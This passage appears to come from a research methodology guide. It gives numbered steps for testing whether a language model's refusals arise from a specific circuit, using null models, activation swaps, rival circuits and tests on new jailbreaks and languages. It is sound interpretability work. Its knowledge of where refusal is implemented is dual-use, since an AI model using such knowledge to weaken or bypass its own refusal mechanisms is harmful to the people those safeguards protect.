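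4. **Search the real model and measure fit at different sizes.** Keep only the edges in the proposed circuit. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components could raise accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. If only most of the network can reproduce the refusals, withdraw the question about a circuit and ask how the computation is distributed.
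5. **Run the same search on null models.** Use random weights, the model from before it learned to refuse, and random circuits of the same size. If these score as well as the real result, discard the proposed circuit. The question remains open, because a better search might still find one.
6. **Swap in activations from matched prompts.** Activations from another harmful request should preserve the refusal, and those from a similarly worded harmless request should remove it. If setting the components to zero stops refusals but the harmless activations do not, the components probably support something more general.
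7. **Look for rivals.** Change the search settings, then search again with the first circuit's components excluded. Find prompts or interventions on which the candidates disagree. If two separate circuits can each produce the refusal, stop asking for "the" circuit and report both.
8. **Try new jailbreaks and languages.** If the circuit fails on them, limit the claim to the original kind of prompt. If removing it has no effect, remove possible backups at the same time before deciding that the model doesn't use it.

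The search may find the planted circuit but nothing in the real model that meets the standard. If the researcher used enough prompts to detect a meaningful effect, and repeated searches with other reasonable settings also fail, the researcher should withdraw the question as asked. The answer would then be that the search found no circuit of the specified size and type that accounts for these refusals, although it could find a comparable planted one. A larger circuit, or one built from directions instead of whole components, could still exist.
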